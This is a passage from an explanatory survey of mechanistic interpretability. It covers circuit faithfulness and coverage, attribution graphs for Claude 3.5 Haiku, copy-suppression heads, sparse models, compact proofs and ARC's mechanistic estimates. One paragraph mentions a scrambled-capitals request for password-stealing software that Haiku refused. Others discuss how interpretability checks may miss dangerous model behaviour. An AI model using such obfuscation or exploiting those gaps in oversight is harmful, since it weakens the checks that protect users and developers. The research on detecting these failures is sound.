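| 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first algorithm's intermediate steps are the same for (0, 1) and (1, 0) but different for (0, 0) and (1, 1), and the second algorithm's are the other way round. Yet Méloux and colleagues found both algorithms in the network with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, and they found 159 perfect ways of matching the algorithms' variables to neurons. Sutter and colleagues' proof that any network can match any algorithm relied on very powerful alignment maps, but here the ambiguity appears in six neurons with simple matches.

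Several explanations of the same thing often coexist when they have different purposes or levels of detail. For example, a biologist and a chemist can both be right about digestion. Méloux and colleagues accept this, but they deliberately fixed both purpose and level of detail, so their explanations compete with one another.

Another reply is that people may not need an explanation to be the only one if it lets them predict a network's behaviour or change it as they intend. Méloux and colleagues treat this pragmatic position as a reasonable option. Geng and colleagues assume something similar, since any circuit that reproduces the model's answers meets their standard.

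People who think that understanding requires a single right account can ask for stricter tests, or for explanations that pass several different kinds of test. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who argue that there is one right account, would presumably say the standard tests are too weak to find it. Testing for completeness might help, because if a network contains two parallel circuits, each is perfectly faithful but only the two together are complete. Some of the 85 circuits may fail a completeness test for that reason. However, a completeness test wouldn't help us choose between two interpretations of the same neurons.

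It is unclear how far the result extends to larger networks. XOR has only four cases, apart from a little noise in the inputs, so the tests have few chances to distinguish between explanations. A language model's tasks offer many more cases, but the model also contains vastly more circuits, and enumerating them all is computationally intractable. Nobody knows how many alternatives to the 26 heads exist. There are at least a few, including the simpler circuit that Wang and colleagues built as a comparison and the smaller ones that Li and Janson's optimiser found. All of these scored better than the 26 heads on the faithfulness tests each paper used.

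## How many of the model's behaviours have been explained

A circuit can reproduce a behaviour perfectly and still explain only a tiny part of the model. The 26 heads that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small complete one type of sentence about two people, but the model can also close quotation marks, continue lists and give the approximate location of Paris. *Coverage* is the share of a model for which someone has a tested explanation. To measure it, researchers have to choose whether to calculate that share over the model's behaviours, the inputs people give it, or its components.

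### What to divide by

Components are easy to count because the architecture fixes their number. GPT-2 small, for example, has 144 attention heads, which a researcher can examine one by one. Inputs are nearly as easy. Researchers can draw prompts at random from a body of text and count those on which they can explain the model's behaviour, although the result depends on the text they use.

Nobody has a list of a model's behaviours, and they can be counted in different ways. Making a verb agree with its subject could count as one behaviour, as one for each verb, or as two, because "the dogs bark" is easier than "the dogs that chased the cat bark". Someone who splits the explained behaviours finely and lumps the unexplained ones together can report almost any share as explained.

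Even a fixed list leaves a choice between counting behaviours and weighting them by how often they occur. Suppose a model has exactly 1,000 behaviours, and the $k$-th most common occurs $1/k$ times as often as the most common one (word frequencies roughly follow this pattern). Researchers explain the 500 rarest. By count they have covered half of the model. Weighted by occurrence, they have covered

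$$\frac{\sum_{k=501}^{1000} 1/k}{\sum_{k=1}^{1000} 1/k} \approx \frac{0.69}{7.49} \approx 9\%$$

Another team that explains only the ten most common behaviours has explained 1% of the behaviours but 39% of their occurrences. Published circuits probably resemble the first team's work more closely, since researchers pick behaviours they can isolate with a template, and sentences built from such templates are rare in ordinary text.

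Weighting by occurrence isn't always better, though. A behaviour that appears in one text out of a million gets almost no weight, and it may be the one a safety team is looking for. Greenblatt raised the same difficulty about averaging loss over all text.

### Tracing one prompt at a time

Anthropic's *circuit tracing* avoids the list of behaviours by explaining one output token on one prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, set out the method, and Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic had released in October 2024. It works as follows:

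1. Train a *cross-layer transcoder* to imitate the model's MLP blocks. An ordinary transcoder imitates one layer. Here each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the imitated output of that layer and all later ones.
2. Put the transcoder in place of the MLP blocks and leave the attention heads alone. The result is the *replacement model*.
3. Choose a prompt and correct the replacement model on it. At each layer and token, the researchers add back whatever the transcoder got wrong, as an *error node*. They also freeze the attention patterns and the normalisation at their values from the original run.
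4. Draw the *attribution graph*. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error nodes and the likely next tokens. The edge from a feature $s$ to a feature $t$ has strength $A_{s \to t} = a_s\,w_{s \to t}$, where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ is the weight connecting the two. Thanks to the freezing, the edges into a feature simply add up to its input.
5. Prune the graph to the nodes and edges that most influence the output. This typically removes nine nodes in ten and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained. People then label the remaining features by reading texts that activate them, and group similar ones together.
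6. Test the labelled graph on the original model, by suppressing or boosting features and checking whether other features and the output change as the graph predicts.

Lindsey and colleagues' introductory example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to promote "Austin". The Dallas features also promote "Austin" directly. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and switched on features for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

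The replacement model in step 2 can be scored like any other explanation that can be run. Ameisen and colleagues tested it on a small research model with 18 layers. With their largest transcoder, which has 10 million features, the replacement model's most probable next token matched the original's on 50% of prompts. They used only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence, to leave out uninteresting tokens, so the match rate on ordinary text is probably higher.

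Matching a model's top token may also be easier than matching the rest of its output. In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) looked for the subgraph of a given size that best approximates a model's full output. In a variety of language models, a small subgraph, mostly of early-layer nodes, could reconstruct the top of the output distribution.

After the corrections in step 3 the match is exact, but only because the researchers have added back everything the transcoder missed. A more informative measure is the share of influence on the output that traces back through features to the prompt, rather than starting at an error node that nobody can interpret. In one example graph from Ameisen and colleagues, this share was 61%, compared with 37% for ordinary single-layer transcoders.

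### A quarter of the prompts

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This is the best-known coverage figure for a commercial model, but it is rough, because the researchers chose prompts they thought worth trying and judged for themselves which insights were satisfying. They add that the published cases are successes, and that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They found features for planned rhyme words in only about half of the poems they studied, and couldn't tell whether the transcoder lacked the features or the model hadn't planned.

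Many of the failures occur because the method freezes attention patterns, so it can't explain why the model attends where it does. Ameisen and colleagues give the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which an induction head would complete with "Sally". The attribution graph for Haiku traces the answer to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show why the model attended to it, which older work on induction heads had explained. Similarly, for a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer "B" to a feature active on option B but doesn't show how the model recognised 1945 as the right year.

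Unusual text causes a different failure. When someone asked for password-stealing software in scrambled capitals, Haiku refused, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers couldn't trace the refusal to anything. Graphs also omit inactive features by default, although some answers depend on a feature being switched off. For example, features for famous names suppress the features that make Haiku decline to answer.

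A graph that looks satisfying may also misrepresent the original model. Ameisen and colleagues compared each feature's influence on other features, as computed from the graph, with the effect of ablating that feature in the original model, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. When they perturbed the corrected replacement model and the original in the same way, the effects were reasonably similar one layer later (a cosine similarity of about 0.8) but diverged considerably over further layers.

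Lindsey and colleagues report that a trained person can usually get the overall picture from a graph in one to two hours, plus time for validation. Each graph explains a single token. A 300-word answer has roughly 400 tokens, so tracing all of it this way would take one person 400 to 800 hours.

Later tools have made the graphs easier to produce. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (May 2025) announced a library for popular open-weight models, with an online interface for exploring the results. *Circuit-Tracer* (2025) describes a pipeline for finding, annotating and intervening on such circuits, tested on models with up to 14 billion parameters. Training the transcoder takes the most compute, and *CLT-Forge* (2026) is a library for doing it at scale. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) uses the method to examine how models represent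 different languages, which Lindsey and colleagues had also studied.

Automating the reading of graphs would help most with coverage by input, but there is little evidence so far that it works. *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* proposes a method, but reports results for only one model, Gemma-2-2B, on short factual prompts, and the method doesn't yet model how attention moves information. Even with better tools, failing to find a problem doesn't show that there isn't one. Lindsey and colleagues think that if their method found no problem in a model, this should only modestly reduce suspicion that the model is dangerous, since the method might well have missed one.

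### One head in 144

Coverage by component has produced the most thorough explanation of a single part of a language model, that of the copy-suppression head Nanda offered in the 2023 debate. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studied this head, which is head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 small. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier layers tend to predict "love" again. The head attends back to "love" in the prompt and lowers that word's score, which makes "war" a more likely prediction.

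To measure how much of the head this accounts for, McDougall and colleagues removed everything else it does. They kept its output only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was most inclined to predict next, and from each of those they kept only the part that lowers that same token's score. They then compared the model's predictions on ordinary web text with the predictions after mean-ablating the head's direct effect on the output:

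$$\text{effect explained} = 1 - \frac{\bar{D}_{\text{copy suppression only}}}{\bar{D}_{\text{mean ablation}}} = 76.9\%$$

Each $\bar{D}$ is the average KL divergence from the intact model. The score rises to 88.1% on the 1% of tokens where the head matters most.

The appendix to "Copy Suppression" applies the same procedure to other heads in the last three layers. None scored as high as 77%, but many scored above 50%, so a fair part of the 77% doesn't seem to depend on the head being a copy suppressor.

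The other reason is that the test leaves the head's attention unchanged, so it doesn't check how the head finds the token to suppress. According to the simple explanation, the head looks for the direction in the residual stream that represents the predicted token. When the researchers recomputed the attention using only this direction, the score fell to 25%. They raised it to 61% by also counting related forms of a word (such as "prison" and "prisons") and by fitting two extra numbers for every token in the vocabulary, about 100,000 in total.

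Nanda had put the stricter account at 30% to 40% in the debate. The published figures lie on either side of that range, and the gap between them shows how much the result depends on what the explanation is allowed to use. In the worst remaining failures, the head was usually attending to a capitalised word, so McDougall and colleagues suspect that their rule misses some cases of copy suppression and that the head has no second function. They may be right, but they still can't predict this part of the head's behaviour. In *All's Fair in Love and Love*, a companion post, they call their poor understanding of this input the project's main limitation. They had believed the simple explanation for a long time because they had only run experiments that made it look true.

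They also found no equally clean head in larger models. Even in GPT-2 small this one is unusual. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs* (2024) uses sparse autoencoders to survey the role of every head in the model, and estimates that at least 90% have several unrelated roles. That leaves at most 14 heads with a single role that a sentence could describe. For the other 130 or so, explaining one role explains only part of the head, and there is no obvious way to tell how large a part.

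Researchers are also somewhat selective about which attention heads they study. HeadVis, a 2026 tool presented on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, plots all of a model's heads by metrics such as how strongly they perform induction, because the heads at the extremes are often the interpretable ones. This is a sensible way to find heads worth studying, but success in explaining them is weak evidence that the heads in the middle of the plot can be explained.

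In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI had GPT-4 write a short explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 then tried to predict each neuron's activations from the explanation alone, and the researchers scored the predictions against the real activations, with 1 as a perfect score. Coverage is 100% if writing down an explanation is enough, but just over 1,000 neurons, or about 0.3%, had explanations that scored at least 0.8. The scores also don't test what the rest of the network does with a neuron's activations.

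### Thousands of circuits

In 2024 Marks, Rager and colleagues tried to get around the missing list of behaviours in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, by having a program draw one up. The program sorts pieces of text into clusters according to what happens inside the model when it predicts the next token. It treats each cluster as a behaviour and searches for a circuit of autoencoder features that produces it. This yielded thousands of circuits without anyone choosing the tasks. (The same work used features to remove an unwanted cue from a classifier, which is a matter of editing and not of coverage.)

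Programs have found thousands of circuits, far more than the handful people had worked out by hand, but we can't get the fraction of the model's behaviours that has been explained from this count alone. The clusters of behaviours depend on the clustering method and on how many clusters the researchers ask for, and finding a circuit automatically doesn't mean that anyone understands it. The automatic list does have the advantage of not depending on which behaviours researchers find interesting.

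An explanation of a hand-picked behaviour can cover less than the behaviour's name suggests. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) looked for circuits that distinguish living from non-living things, using pairs such as "The victim was examined by the" and "The victim was blinded by the". Like most such studies, theirs searched only on pairs that the model handled correctly, between 45% and 50% of the pairs for each of four models, so the circuits describe what each model does when it succeeds. In Qwen 3 4B, 1.74% of the connections were enough to reach 85% faithfulness, whereas the other three models needed between 7% and 13%. The circuits carried over unevenly to related tests of the same concept, and Punzo and colleagues warn against treating them as universal animacy circuits.

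### The same task in different words

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested whether a circuit covers the behaviour it is named after. They took four standard tasks: the indirect-object sentences, addition, completing a repeated sequence, and *entity binding*, where the model reads something like "The key is in box D, the rose is in box C" and has to say what box D contains. For each task they wrote variants that changed the wording, length or subject matter but not the task itself. An indirect-object sentence could have three people instead of two, or single letters for names.

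They then used EAP-IG, one of the automatic search methods from the previous section, to find a circuit for each variant, and tested each circuit on the other variants. They counted a transfer as failed if the circuit was less faithful than the variant's own circuit by more than sampling noise could explain. This gave 136 pairs across GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B.

| Task | Pairs of variants | Circuits transfer both ways | One way only | Neither way |
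|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | 21 | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 101 | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated sequences | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 136 | 43 (32%) | 86 (63%) | 7 (5%) |

Entity binding supplies three quarters of the pairs, so the bottom row mostly describes that task. Without it, 15 of 35 pairs (43%) transfer both ways. For indirect objects in GPT-2 small, none of the seven pairs of variants transferred both ways, which is more troubling because people cite this behaviour most often as explained.

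The criterion is strict, since a small drop counts as a failure if it is bigger than the noise. But some drops are very large. In Qwen, the circuit for retrieving the first item in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on questions about the first item and 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Transfer got steadily worse as the distance between positions increased.

A one-way transfer is hard to interpret because the circuit that works on both variants may contain either one more general mechanism or two separate mechanisms. Rai and colleagues ran the search on a dataset that was half addition and half entity binding, two tasks with clearly different circuits, and showed that the second can happen. The table gives faithfulness in Llama, with each circuit limited to 5% of the model's connections.

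| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit looks better than either of the others, and anyone who saw only its scores might conclude that one mechanism handles both tasks. But nearly all of its connections come from the two separate circuits: 28% belong to both, 15% only to the addition circuit and 55% only to the entity-binding circuit. Llama has on the order of a million connections, and this circuit has around 50,000, too many for anyone to notice by reading through them that it combines two circuits.

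A named behaviour such as "completes indirect objects" may consist of several distinct behaviours inside the model, in which case a single circuit covers less than its name suggests. The number of circuits found also does not show how many mechanisms have been explained, since one circuit may contain several.

Rai and colleagues' remedy, which resembles that of Marks and colleagues, is to cluster prompts by which connections matter for each one and search for a circuit in each cluster. The clusters separated the two variants well for the seven pairs where neither circuit transferred. For the other pairs, the circuits from these clusters weren't consistently more distinct than circuits from random groups of prompts, so the method isn't yet a reliable way to count behaviours.

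### Training a network to be easier to explain

The methods so far look for small circuits in a network that has already been trained. In November 2025, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to train networks whose circuits are small from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained language models on Python code and forced nearly all of the weights to be zero, leaving about one in a thousand nonzero in the sparsest models. Each neuron then connects to only a few others, so the network can't easily spread one computation over thousands of connections.

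"Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits" (Gao et al., 2025) tests sparse models on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. For each task, the researchers pruned away as much of the model as they could while keeping its performance, replacing the activations of the removed parts with their average values (mean ablation). The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary models with a similar loss.

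One task is to close a string of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the sparse model, two neurons in the first layer respond to the opening mark. One detects any quotation mark, and the other distinguishes single from double. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second signal to the end of the string, where it determines the output. A person can check every connection in this circuit, but no one can do the same for the 26 heads in GPT-2 small.

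Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more compute to train and run than ordinary models of the same ability. At a fixed size, sparser weights give smaller circuits but a less capable model. Making the model larger improves this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues couldn't keep the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, a small fraction of what commercial models have.

Coverage remains low even in these models. The twenty tasks were hand-made to be simple and are a tiny part of what a model of Python code does. Circuits for harder tasks, such as tracking a variable's type, were more difficult to explain in full, and OpenAI acknowledges that large parts of the models' computation remain uninterpreted. Explaining a sparse model also doesn't explain the ordinary models that people use. Gao and colleagues have preliminary results on this problem from training a sparse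 model alongside an existing dense one, with connections that carry changes in the sparse model's activations over to the dense one.

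## Deriving a network's accuracy from its weights

The criteria so far all involve running a substitute for the network, such as a replacement model, a scrubbed version or a circuit on its own, and comparing the result with the original. In a stricter kind of test, researchers use the explanation to help them work out from the weights how well the network performs. If the explanation misses something important, the answer will be wrong or too vague to use.

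### Shorter proofs

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) score an explanation by the proof it makes possible. They trained 151 transformers, each with one layer, one attention head and no MLP blocks, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The networks were trained from different random seeds and had an average accuracy of 99.92%.

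Running a network on all of the roughly 16.8 million possible inputs proves its exact accuracy, but it takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations and doesn't explain how the network finds the largest number. At the other extreme, proving that the accuracy is at least 0% takes no computation. A good explanation should make it possible to prove a guarantee close to the true accuracy with far less work than checking every input. Each proof therefore gets two scores, the number of operations it takes and how close its guarantee comes to the true accuracy.

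The first part of a proof is an argument, written once, that for any network of a given design, a certain calculation on its weights never gives a number higher than its accuracy. The second part is that calculation, done on one particular network. A false explanation can lead to a weak guarantee but not a false one. This makes the test harder to fool than causal scrubbing, in which a false explanation can score 100% if its errors cancel out.

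The researchers studied one network closely and found a simple algorithm. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one lower, and copies what it attends to. On the input 20, 21, 5, 3, it puts about 77% of its attention on 21 and nearly all the rest on 20, so the network outputs 21. Measurements on the other 150 networks were consistent with the same algorithm.

Part of this knowledge shortens the proof with little downside. The head's output is a weighted average over the four positions, and the researchers proved that if a network is right on certain inputs with at most three different numbers (the largest, the last and one other), it must also be right on more mixed inputs. Checking only the simpler inputs takes about 34 million operations.

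Shorter proofs need the whole explanation of how the network works. Because attention depends almost entirely on a number's size, a proof can group all the numbers well below the largest and assume that the most harmful of them is present. It can also use a single, easily computed bound for the parts of the network that hardly matter, instead of computing their effect for every combination of inputs.

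| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy (average of 151 networks) |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the whole explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without one bookkeeping trick | 2 million | 34.9% |

A network that always answered 63 would be right 6% of the time, so even the last guarantee says something.

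The trick matters because the worst cases of different parts may not occur together. Suppose two parts of the network both contribute to the right answer's lead over the others. When the largest number is 40 they contribute 0 and 10, and when it is 50 they contribute 10 and 0. The lead is 10 in both cases, but a proof that adds up each part's worst case can only guarantee a lead of 0. If the proof first moves whatever depends on the largest number into one part, it can guarantee 10. The researchers wrote 102 proof strategies: the exhaustive check, the 34-million version and 100 variants that combine such shortcuts in different ways.

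Shorter proofs tended to leave less of the network unexplained. The researchers measured this by counting the free numbers still needed to describe the network's behaviour, assuming the proof is right about its structure. The exhaustive check leaves about a billion, the 34-million version 16,000, and the shortest proofs 4,000 to 8,000. More accurate explanations also gave better guarantees. Proofs that assume attention depends on size alone did better on networks where this was closer to the truth, although this accounted for at most 41% of the variation between networks.

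Ayonrinde and Jaburi like the method because it directly rewards accuracy and simplicity, two of the virtues they look for in an explanation, and because explanations that don't trace cause and effect will rarely give a useful guarantee. But a weak guarantee is hard to interpret. It may mean that the explanation is wrong, or that nobody has yet found a good way to turn it into a proof. The last two rows of the table, for example, rest on the same algorithm, but one guarantee is twice the other.

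### Errors with no structure

The larger obstacle is small errors that nobody can explain. Gross and colleagues describe a proof as a kind of ablation in which every part of the network that the explanation leaves out takes its most damaging possible value. Li and Janson's optimal ablation instead uses the least damaging constant.

The difficulty arises in the part of the network that determines where it attends, which is a product of four matrices. The product is very close to one simple pattern, which is about 620 times as strong as the next strongest. A proof that computes the product and then approximates it introduces little error. Approximating the four matrices separately, without multiplying them out, would take less computation. But each approximation leaves a small error, and the proof has to assume that the errors combine in the worst possible way. The resulting limit on the total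 error is orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which makes the guarantee useless.

A hundred errors of size 1 with random signs usually add up to about 10, but they can add up to as much as 100. A proof that relies on the smaller total has to show that the signs don't line up. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, understandable reason why a network's errors don't build up from layer to layer. If so, large networks may have accurate explanations that no short proof can use.

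Their networks were tiny, and the team couldn't shorten the part of the proof about copying, even though they knew what the corresponding part of the network did. They also learned nothing surprising about the networks from the proofs. They suggest relaxing the demand for worst-case guarantees, and the Alignment Research Center has since tried this. Others have looked for more structure in networks, so that less of a network counts as noise.

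### The Clock and the Pizza

Researchers have returned several times to the modular-addition task from the first section. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, explained a one-layer transformer that adds two numbers modulo 113:

1. The network places each number $a$ on a circle, at the angle $wa$, where $w = 2\pi k/113$ for some whole number $k$.
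2. The attention heads and the MLP block compute the cosine and sine of $w(a+b)$, using identities such as $\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa \cos wb - \sin wa \sin wb$.
3. For each possible answer $c$, the network outputs a score proportional to $\cos w(a+b-c)$, which is highest when $c$ is the right answer.

One circle would be unreliable, because the right answer scores 1 on it and the closest wrong answer scores 0.998. The network uses five circles with different values of $k$. A wrong answer that scores close to 1 on one circle scores lower on others, so the right answer has a clearly higher total. Nanda and colleagues supported this account by inspecting the weights and ablating individual frequencies.

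Soon afterwards, Zhong, Liu and colleagues found in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) that small changes to a network's design or starting weights can lead it to learn a different algorithm for the same task. They called the algorithm described above the Clock. In the other, the Pizza, the network takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle.

An ordinary clock face shows how this works. The midpoint between 9 and 5 lies in the direction of 7, and twice 7 is 14, which is 2 on a clock. That is the right answer to 9 plus 5. The midpoint between 3 and 11 lies in the direction of 1, and twice 1 is 2, which is also right. But 2 and 8 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the clock and gives no direction. The Pizza's score on one circle is therefore proportional to

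$$\left|\cos \tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos w(a+b-c)$$

and it is weak for pairs that are nearly opposite. The network has to rely on its other circles for those pairs. The Clock's score has no such factor, so researchers can distinguish the two algorithms by keeping the sum fixed and varying the difference between the numbers. Some networks run several algorithms in parallel. Nanda and colleagues' explanation still holds for the network they studied, but it is not a general explanation of networks that do modular addition.

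Even for a single network, one step remained a black box. Researchers knew what the MLP block had to produce, but they confirmed that it did so by running numbers through it. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, explained this step in transformers that use the Pizza. Their explanation relies on an identity of the form

$$\int_0^{2\pi} \text{ReLU}\big(\cos(\varphi - \theta)\big)\cos(2\varphi - \gamma)\,d\varphi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos(2\theta - \gamma)$$

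where ReLU is the rule that replaces negative numbers with zero. If $\theta$ is the midpoint's angle, $w(a+b)/2$, and $\gamma$ is $wc$, the right-hand side is the score the network needs, with the angle already doubled. Each neuron has its own value of $\varphi$ and contributes one thin rectangle to the area under the curve, so the MLP block as a whole approximates the integral. How well it does so depends on how evenly the neurons' values of $\varphi$ are spread. The researchers' aim was to use this to limit the block's error in time proportional to its number of weights, without running every pair of numbers through every neuron.

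### Rival accounts of the same networks

Modular addition is an example of a *group*, a set of operations that can be combined and undone. The 120 ways of reordering five cards form another. Researchers trained networks with one hidden layer to take two reorderings and output the single reordering equivalent to doing one and then the other.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) concluded in *A Toy Model of Universality* that these networks represent each reordering as a matrix, multiply the matrices and find the answer that best matches the product. Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) concluded in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* that the same kind of network sorts reorderings into families, such as all those that move the first card to fourth place, and uses the families to narrow down the answer.

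Both teams could find evidence because an observation that fits one account will often fit the other. A reordering can be written as a matrix of zeros and ones, with a 1 in the first column and fourth row if the first card moves to fourth place. A single entry then shows whether the reordering belongs to a particular family.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations*, used compact proofs to examine the disagreement. They couldn't get a useful guarantee from either earlier explanation alone. They then found more structure in the networks, which brought the two explanations closer together. The networks are nearly symmetric, so changing one input by a group operation changes the output in a corresponding way. Roughly speaking, one check can therefore replace many, as long as the proof also limits how far the network departs from perfect symmetry.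 For networks trained on reorderings of five cards, proofs based on their explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks, in about a third of the time needed to check every input.

Proofs revealed a gap in both accounts that earlier tests had not. But they save little computation on a task with only 14,400 possible inputs, and more than half of the networks didn't get the 95% accuracy guarantee. It is unclear whether those networks use some other algorithm or the proof underestimates their accuracy.

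### Estimates in place of guarantees

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that funded Gross and colleagues' work, now looks for estimates instead of proofs. For *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny trained networks announced in January 2026, ARC defines an explanation as a *mechanistic estimate* of a network's loss or of a related quantity such as its accuracy. The estimate has to come from reasoning about the network's structure, not from trying it on examples. For example, someone who knows only that a network chooses among ten answers could estimate its accuracy at 10%, which is a mechanistic estimate, though a very crude one.

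The obvious alternative is random sampling, which means running the network on many inputs and averaging the results. With $N$ samples, the average squared error is the variance of a single result divided by $N$, so ten times as many runs cut it to a tenth. ARC's *matching sampling principle* is the conjecture that some mechanistic estimate always does at least as well for the same amount of computation, given suitable advice about the network. The advice matters for trained networks because their weights might be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody could recover how the network works from them, as cryptographers believe is possible with a program's code. ARC expects to get the advice by watching the training.

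*Competing with sampling* (Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues, 2025) connects this goal to preventing catastrophes. Suppose developers have a detector for catastrophic outputs and train a model to avoid setting it off. Sampling will show them only failures common enough to turn up. A good estimate from the weights might reveal a one-in-a-billion failure that nobody has seen.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has no formal definition of "mechanistic". *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), by one of its researchers, offers the rule of thumb that a mechanistic estimate should not rely on unexamined behaviour resembling examined behaviour. Its example is estimating the average score of the numbers up to $2^{30}$, where a number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. If 520 of 1,000 randomly chosen numbers score +1 and 480 score −1, a sampler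 would estimate the average as $40/1{,}000 = 0.04$. A mechanistic estimator could instead presume that both scores are equally likely and that each number's score is independent of the others. The 1,000 checks then give information only about those 1,000 numbers, so the estimate is $40/2^{30}$, or about 0.00000004.

That presumption could be badly wrong for some other quantity. ARC conjectures that every such failure has a structural reason, which someone could find and give to the estimator as advice.

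### Ten weights, worked through

The networks that ARC has studied longest take a list of numbers and output the position of the second-largest. They read the numbers one at a time and keep a small memory made of hidden neurons. At each step, the network multiplies the memory by one set of weights, adds the new number multiplied by a second set, and replaces negative results with zero. After the last number, a third set of weights turns the memory into a score for each position.

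The smallest network has two hidden neurons and ten weights. Its input is only two numbers, $x$ and $y$, so the second-largest is the smaller one. About 1 in 13,000 of its answers is wrong.

The researchers first rescaled the hidden neurons, which leaves the outputs unchanged, so that the weights on incoming numbers became +1 and −1. For positive $x$, the neurons then end up holding

$$u = \text{ReLU}(y - px) \qquad v = \text{ReLU}(rx - y)$$

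where $p$ is a weight between 0 and 1 and $r$ is a weight of at least 1. The network says that $y$ is smaller when $Bv - Au$ is positive, where $A$ and $B$ are positive numbers obtained from the output weights. There are three cases:

- If $y$ is below $px$, only $v$ is active. The network says that $y$ is smaller, and it is.
- If $y$ is above $rx$, only $u$ is active. The network says that $x$ is smaller, and it is.
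- If $y$ lies between $px$ and $rx$, both neurons are active, and the network compares $(Ap + Br)\,x$ with $(A + B)\,y$. It is always right only if the two expressions in brackets are equal.

When $x$ is negative, there are three similar cases involving the other two memory weights. The network can therefore make mistakes only in the two of the six regions that contain the line $x = y$. In both, training has made the two coefficients equal to within about one part in 2,048. The network fails only when $x$ and $y$ are closer together than that, and only on one side of the line.

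The test inputs come from a bell curve that has no preferred direction in the plane of $x$ and $y$. The error rate is therefore the angle between the line $x = y$ and the line where the network changes its answer, as a share of a full turn. The angle is about $1/4{,}096$ of a radian on each side of the origin, which makes $1/2{,}048$ altogether. The error rate is then

$$\frac{1}{2\pi \times 2^{11}} \approx \frac{1}{13{,}000}$$

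which is very close to the measured rate. The calculation takes a handful of operations, while sampling would take tens of thousands of runs to find even a few mistakes.

The analysis also shows how to build a better network by hand. If all four memory weights have size 1, $u$ becomes $\text{ReLU}(y - x)$ and $v$ becomes $\text{ReLU}(x - y)$. With output weights of +1 and −1, the network is always right. For example, on the inputs 3 and 5, $u$ is 2 and $v$ is 0, so the network answers that 3 is smaller.

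### Counting surprise

An estimate can be accurate by luck or because someone checked every case by brute force, so ARC uses *surprise accounting* to decide whether an estimate amounts to full understanding. The method measures the remaining coincidence in bits, where one bit is the surprise of correctly calling a fair coin flip.

Suppose a network answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions correctly. Without an explanation, this is as surprising as correctly calling 1,000 coin flips, which is 1,000 bits of surprise. If an explanation shows that the answers follow from 20 weights all having the right sign, the surprise falls to 20 bits. The total surprise includes both the surprising facts that the explanation relies on and any surprise left over once one knows the explanation. ARC calls a network fully understood when this total is no more than the number of bits of optimisation that went into choosing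 the network. Training that picks one network out of $2^{20}$ equally likely ones has done 20 bits of optimisation, so we should expect 20 bits of surprise.

For the ten-weight network, the researchers count as follows:

- 14 bits for checking the signs of the ten weights and whether each of the four memory weights is larger or smaller than 1.
- 4 bits for checking which coefficient is larger in each of the four regions where the network is always right.
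- 22 bits for the two near-equalities, at 11 bits each.

The total is 40 bits, and almost no surprise is left over, because the calculation is essentially exact. (The 4 bits in the middle look redundant. Which coefficient is larger in those regions follows from whether the memory weights are larger or smaller than 1, which is already in the first 14 bits.)

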